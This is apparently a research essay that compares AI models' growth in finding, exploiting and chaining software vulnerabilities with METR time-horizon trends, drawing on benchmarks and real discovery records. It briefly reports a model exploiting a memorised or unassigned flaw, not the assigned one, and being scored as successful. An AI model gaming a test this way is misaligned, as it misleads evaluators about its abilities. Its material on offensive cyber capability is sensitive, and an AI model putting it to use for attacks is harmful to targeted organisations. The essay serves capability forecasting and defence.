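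In one of the runs with the larger input, o3 also reported a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, which occurs when two connections share a session and one of them logs off. A smaller input built around the logoff command might have revealed it too. Heelan put the ratio of real reports to false ones at about 1 to 50, so finding the new flaw also depended on an expert willing to read many false reports.

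Adding code can make models worse at recognising vulnerabilities even when the total amount of code is small. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four inexpensive models on vulnerable functions shown alone, with the functions they call, or with the functions that call them. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of one set of functions when it saw them alone, but only 54% when it also saw the functions they call. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised about 98% either way. But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) makes the related criticism that tests on code taken from around known flaws can't measure how many false reports a model would produce on a whole project.

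More code doesn't always make the job harder, however. *SoK* (2025) reports that models detected flaws better in longer functions, possibly because those functions contain more of the relevant evidence. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) finds that many real flaws depend on code outside the function, but that adding surrounding code indiscriminately doesn't solve the problem. Whether the model gets the right code seems to matter more than how much it gets.

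The clearest test of this used 35 real flaws in the logic of C and C++ programs, such as missing permission checks. Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code in four ways and ran each of them three times:

| What the model received | Flaws found in at least one run | False reports in an average run | False reports per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function at a time | 9 | 2,009 | 223 |
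| The whole program, to explore freely | 5 | 410 | 82 |
| The whole program and a ranked list of functions | 13 | 1,060 | 82 |
| One function at a time, with related code and a summary of the program's security rules | 20 | 1,732 | 87 |

The model found the fewest flaws when it could explore freely, even though it had access to all the evidence. It did best when given one function at a time, along with selected information about the rest of the program. This supports dividing the search into parts, if each part includes the right context.

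As the last column shows, every method except showing functions alone produced between 82 and 87 false reports for each flaw it found. Much of the gap between 5 flaws and 20 may therefore come from examining and reporting on more code, rather than from judging it better. Adding context to single functions did improve the reports, since it cut false reports per flaw by more than half. Some reports counted as false may describe real flaws that nobody had recorded.

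### Work within a single attempt

If each piece of a search is a short task, letting a model work longer on it shouldn't help much. An experiment in *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) seems to show this. It let GPT-5.5 run more commands on the 500 file-finding tasks described earlier. Its score rose slightly when the limit went from 15 commands to 30, then levelled off, and fell sharply at 100. The model kept collecting plausible files but didn't get better at choosing among them.

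But in that test the model could only read files, so it could not check its suspicions. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to predict inputs that reveal flaws, measures what feedback adds. Across seven setups, feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. The share of attempts that reached the right function rose from 63% to 75%, and the success rate among those attempts rose from 31% to 48%. Most of the gain therefore came after the model had reached the right function, as one would expect if confirming a flaw takes several rounds of testing.

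Even when a model knows roughly where to look, confirming a flaw can take a lot of work. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in two engines that run JavaScript in web browsers. The researchers told each model which source files to examine and what type of flaw to look for, but not its location in those files. The model then had 90 minutes to write an input that triggered the flaw.

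GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks and took 103 turns on average. The open-weight model GLM-5 averaged 95 turns but solved only 13 tasks (4%). The two models used different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. If every task required 100 steps in a row to succeed, these results would mean that GPT-5.5 gets each step right about 99.5% of the time and GLM-5 about 97%. That difference would hardly show up in a single short reading.

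GLM-5 probably has almost no chance on many of the flaws, so repeated attempts may not let it catch up with GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. If each GLM-5 attempt had an independent 3.8% chance on every flaw, 23 attempts would match GPT-5.5's single attempt, which would be affordable with such a cheap model. Adding a second strong model does help. On one of the browser engines, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine tasks that GPT-5.5 missed, although Opus solved far fewer overall.

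Time also limited Opus 4.6, which ran out of its 90 minutes on 208 tasks but solved 73% of those it finished. The tasks it finished were probably easier, so more time wouldn't have raised its overall score to 73%. Still, these results don't fit well with the idea that a model finds a flaw either quickly or not at all.

In the shortest kind of task, a model answers immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt (2025) measured time horizons on maths problems under this condition in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every nine months. The same model's horizon is far longer on METR's software tasks, where it can reason and use tools, and METR's horizons double about twice as fast.

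If spotting flaws at a glance improves at Greenblatt's slower rate, better models would improve quick scans more slowly than long investigations. Most of the growth in what quick scans find would then have to come from reading code more cheaply and covering more of it. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt's problems were in mathematics, Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long they would take people, and models that scan code can normally write out some reasoning before they answer.

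### Local and scattered evidence

How well a search can be split into short tasks also depends on where the evidence for a flaw lies. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Only 151 were vulnerable, and none of them could be confirmed as such from the function alone. In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, the missing evidence was in another function. In another 40% to 47%, it concerned the values that other code passes in.

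Taken literally, that would rule out finding vulnerabilities by reading one function at a time. Yet Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, gave a model single functions, and it correctly explained 39 out of 50 recent flaws. One was in a login function that gives the same error message for an unknown user and a wrong password, but takes longer to respond when the password is wrong. An attacker could use the delay to learn which users exist.

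The two results are compatible because a function can contain enough evidence to suspect a flaw but not enough to confirm it. Liu and Böhme's method gives the conditions under which each suspected flaw would be real, and someone must then check those conditions against the rest of the program. The method produced 7.9 findings for every known flaw it explained, or about six per function. At that rate, it would produce around 600,000 findings for a program with 100,000 functions. Ordinary functions might yield fewer, but spotting possible flaws would still be easier than confirming them.

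Some flaws look suspicious only when a model sees two pieces of code together. In an example from Lira and colleagues, one function in libgit2, a library for managing versions of code, reports success but returns an empty result. A function in another file uses that result without checking it. The empty result could be safe if the second function handled it.

Evidence of a vulnerability can also be spread across a whole program. libvirt, which manages virtual machines, had a function that let users change a timeout setting. Every line was correct, but the function accepted requests from users with read-only permission, which similar functions refuse. Armillotta and colleagues use this example to show why a model needs to know a program's own rules. A model that knows this rule can see the flaw in a single step.

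Scattered evidence therefore doesn't always mean a long chain of reasoning, and local evidence doesn't always mean a short one:

| | Few dependent steps | Many dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence mostly in one place** | FreeBSD's missing length check | OpenBSD's number wraparound |
| **Evidence scattered** | libvirt's missing permission check | Many flaws in browser engines |

Broad reading that uses little compute should work best on flaws like FreeBSD's. Flaws like libvirt's also suit short tasks, but only if the system first gathers the right context. The time horizon should matter most for the flaws in the right-hand column, which require a model to keep a line of reasoning or experiment going. None of these studies counts how many undiscovered flaws fall into each group.

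The mix of simple flaws and ones that need long investigations probably differs between programs. Carlini and colleagues argue that people have examined critical software so often that almost all the trivial bugs are gone. Most remaining flaws in such software may need long investigations, while a program that few people have checked may still be full of simple ones. Cheap scanning would also change the mix over time, because it removes the simple flaws first. Discovery could then depend mainly on how much code models read in the early years, and more on their time horizons later.

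## Do finding, exploiting and chaining vulnerabilities improve together?

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to exploit it, and even a working exploit rarely gives control of a whole network. That usually takes chaining, which means linking many steps into one attack. A forecaster could use one predictor for finding, exploiting and chaining if models improve at all three at the same rate, but if the rates differ, forecasters could infer little about the other skills from a large gain in one.

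### A leap in exploiting and a smaller rise in finding

In the first of two comparisons between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues tested how often each model could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mozilla has since fixed all of these flaws. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 could therefore find these flaws but could not reliably exploit them.

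The second comparison is the single-run test, described earlier, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next:

| Worst crash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
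| Tier 5 (full takeover) | 0 | 10 |

From Opus 4.6 to Mythos, mild crashes rose from just under 4% of entry points to 8.5%, while full takeovers rose from none to ten, or 0.14%. By itself, this experiment is only moderate evidence that exploiting improved faster than finding, because ten takeovers is a small sample. If Mythos had been only 2.3 times as likely as Opus 4.6 to achieve a takeover, as it was for mild crashes, there would still be about a 3% chance that all ten came from Mythos.

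The Firefox result shows a much larger improvement, but Carlini and colleagues give no exact number of attempts for either model. If each made 400, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 45%. A difference in the number of attempts can't explain the increase, because even if Mythos had made ten times as many as Opus 4.6, its success rate would still have been nine times as high. The 181 successes count successful attempts, not distinct flaws, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of them. The test copy of Firefox also lacked the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the program.

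Comparing percentages can mislead in another way, because a success rate of 0.5% can grow ninetyfold while one of 50% can only double. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, allow a fairer comparison. The odds of a Firefox exploit, with 400 attempts per model, rose about 160-fold, while the odds of a mild crash rose 2.4-fold. Many of the 7,000 entry points probably lead to no flaw that any model could trigger, which would hide some of the improvement in finding. But even if only 1,000 of them led to such a flaw, the odds of a mild crash would have risen only fourfold.

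Mythos is sometimes much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It found several memory errors in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not built a working remote exploit for any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did build exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. The gap between finding and exploiting therefore depends on the target's defences as well as on the model.

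### The same flaws, stage by stage

A cleaner comparison would follow one set of flaws from discovery to exploit. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, did this for most of the route, using 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They gave each model a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, so the models didn't have to search. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one run:

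| Stage | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 24 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | 12 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Mythos triggered about one and a half times as many flaws as Opus 4.7, but it completed 18 exploits while Opus 4.7 completed none. Its runs cost $204 on average, compared with $30 for Opus 4.7, so part of its lead may come from using more compute.

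A simple model of a chain of dependent steps can reproduce both the small gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos at the early stages and the large gap at the end. In its successful runs, Mythos gained some control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns and needed between 110 and 200 turns to run its own code. Opus 4.7 gained some control on 12 of the 41 flaws, which is the result expected if it gets each of 40 turns right 97% of the time. At that rate, it would get through 155 turns, the midpoint of Mythos's range, less than 1% of the time, for an expected total of about a third of one complete exploit across the 41 flaws. Mythos gained some control on 35 flaws, which implies a rate of 99.6% per turn and predicts about 22 complete exploits, compared with the 18 it actually produced.

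This calculation is rough because it treats the best of three runs as a single run and takes all its turn counts from Mythos's successes. But it shows how one improvement, fewer errors per step, could improve finding a little and exploiting a lot. The weaker models may instead have lacked a particular idea they needed to escape the sandbox. Both explanations fit Lee and Brumley's observation that failed runs got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left, which suggests that a shortage of turns wasn't the main problem.

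*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that exploiting requires sustained work. It gave models 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, each with an input that already triggers the flaw. With two hours per flaw and the standard defences switched off, Mythos exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. When given up to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes and stayed at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos was still completing new ones well after two hours.

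That is how a model with a longer time horizon should behave. However, some failures had little to do with how long a model can keep working. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited only seven flaws, partly because it often decided early that a flaw couldn't be exploited. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A model that gives up more readily can score lower even if its underlying ability has improved.

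The gap between models also depends on the defences. Mythos exploited about ten times as many of these flaws as Opus 4.6, compared with a ninetyfold difference on Firefox. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences back on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos succeeded again on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, and Opus 4.6 on none of its 15. Any single estimate of how fast exploiting improves would therefore depend heavily on which defences the tester had left on.

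Finding and exploiting are also hard to separate. In another 69 tasks, Mythos took control through a flaw other than the assigned one, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally it dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of their main scores, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. A model that is better at finding flaws has more to choose from, which makes exploiting easier.

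### Scores near the maximum

Some tests can no longer measure how fast a skill is growing, and CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a known flaw from a description, is close to this point. Tech Jack Solutions lists scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, and warns that some published scores cover only 300 of the 1,507 tasks and shouldn't be compared with full runs. In June 2026, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, the later Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, less than a point above Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5-Cyber had the highest score, 85.6%.

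The flattening in scores could mean that models have almost stopped improving at confirming flaws, or that most of the remaining tasks are faulty or extremely difficult. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so the flattening isn't good evidence that finding has stalled while exploiting improves rapidly.

Capture-the-flag tasks have followed a similar course. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts. An article on gentic.news, *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos*, gives slightly different figures from AISI's next round of tests:

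| Model | Success on AISI's expert-level tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos's two scores differ by more than the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5, so these results don't show which model is better. They are also weak evidence of whether finding or exploiting improved faster, because a capture-the-flag task usually requires both.

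Models come even closer to a perfect score on the longest tasks in the suite AISI uses to estimate time horizons. Mythos solved all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Models fail almost a third of expert-level attempts but hardly ever fail these longest tasks, which is odd. The two results may come from different sets of tasks. If they come from the same set, the tasks that take experts longest are not the ones models fail most often.

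OpenAI has stopped using its own capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because its models score too close to the maximum. Scores on its exploit tests are also heading toward the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of ExploitBench's vulnerabilities in training, so it rebuilt the test with 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt version.

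The perfect score depended partly on memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same version of V8 and used that one to take control. OpenAI gave it full marks for the task.

But the two scores measure different things, so the drop from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much the model had memorised. ExploitBench gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and partial marks for partial progress. The 39% is probably an average over repeated attempts at a complete exploit, since marking each of 20 flaws as exploited or not could only give multiples of 5%. If every attempt at every flaw had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 92% of the flaws. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder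 than others. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

The rebuilt test is still the better guide to growth because it leaves more room for improvement. On the original, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, so GPT-6 Astra could gain at most 21.5 points. Its score was about a quarter higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the rebuilt test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits that had held it back, and GPT-6 Astra's score was between three and seven times as high.

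ExploitGym scores are further from the maximum, but they depend on who runs the test. GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the flaws in Wang and colleagues' test and 26% in OpenAI's. OpenAI probably allowed more time, and it may have counted successes differently. GPT-5.5 would have scored 23% in Wang and colleagues' test if they had counted exploits that used another flaw. Mythos's 17% in their study and GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% in OpenAI's therefore shouldn't be treated as a trend.

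### Linked steps across a network

AISI tests chaining on cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

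With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the range, finishing it in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, was harder. The first version of Mythos got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before the industrial part, but the later version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

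Even on a single range, how fast models seem to improve depends on the scoring. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos, the average number of steps rose by 38%, while completed attacks went from none to three. Researchers often measure finding by counting flaws but measure exploiting by complete success, which could similarly exaggerate any difference between the two skills.

The step counts are also weak evidence that a few difficult steps matter more than the length of the chain. A model that averaged 16 steps and was equally reliable at each would complete all 32 about 22% of the time. It would have only about an 8% chance of failing ten times in a row, as Opus 4.6 did. This suggests that some steps stopped Opus 4.6 much more often than others. If so, learning to get past one obstacle could improve a model's results on a range as much as getting better at long tasks in general.

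In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, a simulated company with stronger security controls. AISI planted no route through it, so models have to find their own. The range therefore tests some finding as well as chaining. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model, never succeeded.

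*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI, which built the test and had watched earlier models improve on The Last Ones, had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup gave the model an unintended foothold, so it skipped part of the work AISI meant to test. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on this range were below about 78%. Its success rate against a company with active defenders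 could be far lower.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, if it had the same foothold. The success rate rose from none to all in one generation, a larger change than any in the tests of finding vulnerabilities. But progress will look abrupt on a range scored only as solved or unsolved, and AISI's headline result doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to solving it.

### Which skill most resembles a long task

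The best comparison across all three skills is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because testers ran both models on the same tests. Besides the exploit tests and Zero Energy, OpenAI used an earlier version of SEC-bench Pro that covers only browser engines. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-step attacks.

| Test | Main skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in the odds of success |
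|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding and triggering | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5-fold |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7-fold |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploiting | 5.5% to 11.5% | 39.0% | 5-fold to 11-fold |
| CyScenarioBench | Chaining | 27% | 59% | 3.9-fold |
| Zero Energy | Chaining, some finding | None | All 11 completed runs | Too few runs to say |

Finding improved least and chaining improved considerably more, but the two tests of exploiting gave different results. On ExploitGym, exploiting improved only slightly faster than finding, possibly because some of its 898 flaws can't be exploited. If half of them can't, the odds of exploiting the rest rose 3.6-fold, close to the figure for chaining. The safest reading is that exploiting and chaining have both improved faster than finding, but these tests can't show which of the two improved more.

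Irregular's FrontierCyber results suggest that human effort may be a poor predictor of these skills. The test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and a task may require a model to find a new flaw or exploit a known one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the tasks rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the ratings didn't help predict which tasks it would solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% in the same categories. Neither model solved any tasks rated elite, the top category.

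Of the three skills, chaining across a network is most like what METR means by a long task. An attack on The Last Ones is a single task that would take an expert about 20 hours. Many of its steps depend on earlier ones succeeding, so 32 copies of a model couldn't each take one step and work at the same time. Larger token budgets also kept improving results, up to the limit that AISI tested.

Exploiting well-defended software is close to a long task. Professional testers told Carlini and colleagues that some exploits Mythos wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. But an exploit is possible only if the defences leave a way through, however long a model can keep working. Finding vulnerabilities is the least like a long task of the three skills, because a team can divide a search among many copies of a model, and some flaws take only a few steps to confirm once a model is looking at the right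 code.

The time horizon should therefore predict chaining and exploiting better than discovery. A common cause, such as fewer errors per step, could still drive all three, but a forecaster would need to estimate separately how each relates to the time horizon. For example, applying the ninetyfold increase from the Firefox result to Opus 4.6's mild crashes in the open-source programs would have predicted more than 20,000 such crashes for Mythos, from only 7,000 entry points.

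## Do discoveries in real software follow the time-horizon curve?

Real software offers a more direct test than any benchmark, because nobody planted the flaws and no model could have learned the answers in training. AI systems had only a handful of confirmed discoveries in 2024 and thousands by late 2026, while the longest time horizons METR measured grew from under an hour to at least 12 hours. Both increased, but it is much harder to tell whether their growth rates are related.

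### The record since 2024

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found its first flaw in real software in autumn 2024, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* (2025). It was a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, and existing automated tests had missed it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held for fully automatic systems, the finalists detected 86% of the planted flaws in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. The teams had newer models and a year to improve their systems, so we can't tell from the contest how much each contributed. By late 2025, OpenAI's agent Aardvark had found 10 vulnerabilities that received CVE identifiers, and Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes in six months.

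Fort's company, AISLE, has focused on software that experts had already checked extensively. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) reports that its system found all 12 zero-days in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, after finding three the previous autumn. Including the April release, Fort credits AISLE with 20 of the 23 zero-days that OpenSSL disclosed over three releases. AISLE also found three flaws in FreeBSD on April 13, six days after Anthropic presented what Mythos Preview had found there. AISLE had five CVEs in curl by early 2026, and AISLE (2026) counts six more among the record 18 in curl's June release.

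The best record of what successive models found in one program comes from Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The 22 were among the 112 bugs mentioned earlier, all of which were real. Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. GPT-6 Cyber later found the 81 high-severity flaws described earlier, so Mythos Preview had not found them all.

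The largest totals come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws with Mythos before attackers have comparable models. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious flaws, but human reviewers had checked only 198 reports. A month later, in its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

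Anthropic publishes more about its own scan of open-source projects, which is separate from the partners' work. By November 2, this scan had produced 37,966 candidates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone checks it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 of those.

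The table sets the main finds beside the longest horizon that METR had measured for any model released by then:

| When | Model and system | Target | Confirmed flaws | Who confirmed them | Longest METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Google's Big Sleep agent | SQLite | 1 | SQLite's developers | Under 1 hour |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, with no tools | Part of the Linux kernel | 1 | Heelan and Linux's maintainers | About 2 hours |
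| Autumn 2025 to April 2026 | AISLE's system, using several models | OpenSSL | 20 | OpenSSL's maintainers | 2 to 12 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold | Firefox | 22 | Mozilla | About 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview in Mozilla's scaffold | Firefox | 271 | Mozilla | At least 12 hours |
| April 2026 | AISLE's system | FreeBSD | 3 | FreeBSD's security team | At least 12 hours |
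| August 2026 | AISLE's system | curl | 6 | curl's maintainers | At least 12 hours |
| By November 2026 | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | Open-source projects | 6,009 | Outside security firms | At least 12 hours |

### Growth in finds and growth in the horizon

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew at least twelvefold and the number of flaws found grew about 6,000-fold. Most of that difference reflects the size of the searches. Big Sleep found its flaw in a single program, whereas Anthropic had scanned more than a thousand projects by May 2026.

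In Firefox, the trends in security fixes and AI time horizons look quite different. METR's longest horizon rose from about one hour to about five during 2025, with no visible effect on the number of security bugs Mozilla fixed, which stayed at 20 to 30 a month. That number then rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April, at least fourteen times the 2025 level.

Mozilla credits both better models and a better scaffold. It had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on risky parts of the code, but they produced too many false positives to be useful. Its new scaffold lets the model write and run test cases, so the model can discard suspected bugs it can't reproduce. Models may have needed a minimum level of skill before they could help with Firefox, and if so, a lengthening time horizon might still have given some warning. But the models of late 2025 might have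 found many of these flaws if Mozilla had built the scaffold sooner.

Two experiments come closer to isolating the model. CyberGym's researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same agent software and the latest code of 431 open-source projects, without describing any flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos one run each at about 7,000 entry points, as described earlier. The table compares both with the change in Firefox. Its last column shows how much the horizon would have grown between the models' release dates on METR's trend, using doubling times of 131 and 89 days:

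| Models | Search | Growth in finds | Growth in the horizon on METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 431 projects, same agent | From 7 to 22 zero-days, or 3.1-fold | 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | About 7,000 entry points, one run each | 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold, in mild crashes | 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Firefox, with a different scaffold and amount of searching | From 22 to 271 flaws, or 12-fold | 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold |

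In both fixed searches, discoveries grew somewhat faster than the time-horizon trend. If discoveries grow as a power *k* of the horizon, as in the earlier formula, a *k* of about 1.8 would fit both searches. Fitting the Firefox figures would take a *k* between 5 and 8. Much of the increase in Firefox discoveries therefore probably came from Mozilla's scaffold and more searching, although Mythos's advantage may also be larger on a difficult target like Firefox.

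A *k* of 1.8 is a rough estimate from two pairs of models. GPT-4.1 made only 7 finds and GPT-5 only 22, so the true ratio between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 7. The horizon figures also come from a trend line rather than measurements of these models. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering, so its horizon was probably below the trend for its date, and Mythos may have been above it. Either would mean the horizon grew more than the table shows, which would make *k* smaller.

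### What else moves the counts

Even within Project Glasswing, the growth rate depends on which stage of the work someone counts. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the rest come from Anthropic:

| Stage of Anthropic's open-source scan | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Implied doubling time |
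|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 7.5 months |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 months |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | 2.0 months |

METR's time horizon has doubled every 2.9 months since 2024, or every 4.3 months if measured from 2023. The number of reports to maintainers follows the horizon almost perfectly, but it is an unreliable measure of discovery because it also depends on how fast people can check and send reports, and on how many reports Anthropic sends unchecked. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review.

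The number of candidates didn't grow steadily either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 in early September. Anthropic had taken more than three months to add about 3,000 candidates, and it added almost 12,000 in the next two months. Newer models may have contributed to the jump, but Anthropic may also simply have scanned more code.

The number of confirmed findings is limited more by how fast people review them than by how many the models find. Between April and November, outside firms reviewed roughly 30 findings a day. At that pace, they would need nearly three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing new. A model that found twice as many flaws would add to the backlog without changing the number confirmed each month.

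**Disclosure** adds further delay. Anthropic normally keeps a flaw's details private for 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. In April, Anthropic was reporting thousands of flaws. That month, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, one of which named Glasswing. During a delay, others may also find the same flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

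**Effort** to find flaws rose along with ability. In the count of serious CVEs by Epoch AI (2026), described earlier, the monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The count was around 1,550 in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July, an increase of about 60% in one month. No trend in time horizons is nearly that fast, and Epoch AI suggests that growing interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the rise. Past totals can also change as organisations revise severity ratings. Such revisions raised Epoch AI's figure for the earlier record from about 440 to about 490.

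Discovery counts also depend on the **unit of counting**. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 CVE entries. Mozilla groups bugs that its own team reports, and three of the 41 entries together cover 316 bugs. If OpenSSL had done the same, AISLE's twelve flaws from January might have become one or two CVEs.

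### How many confirmed flaws are vulnerabilities

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were valid. The experience of curl's maintainers seems to contradict this. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. They accepted five, all of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer.

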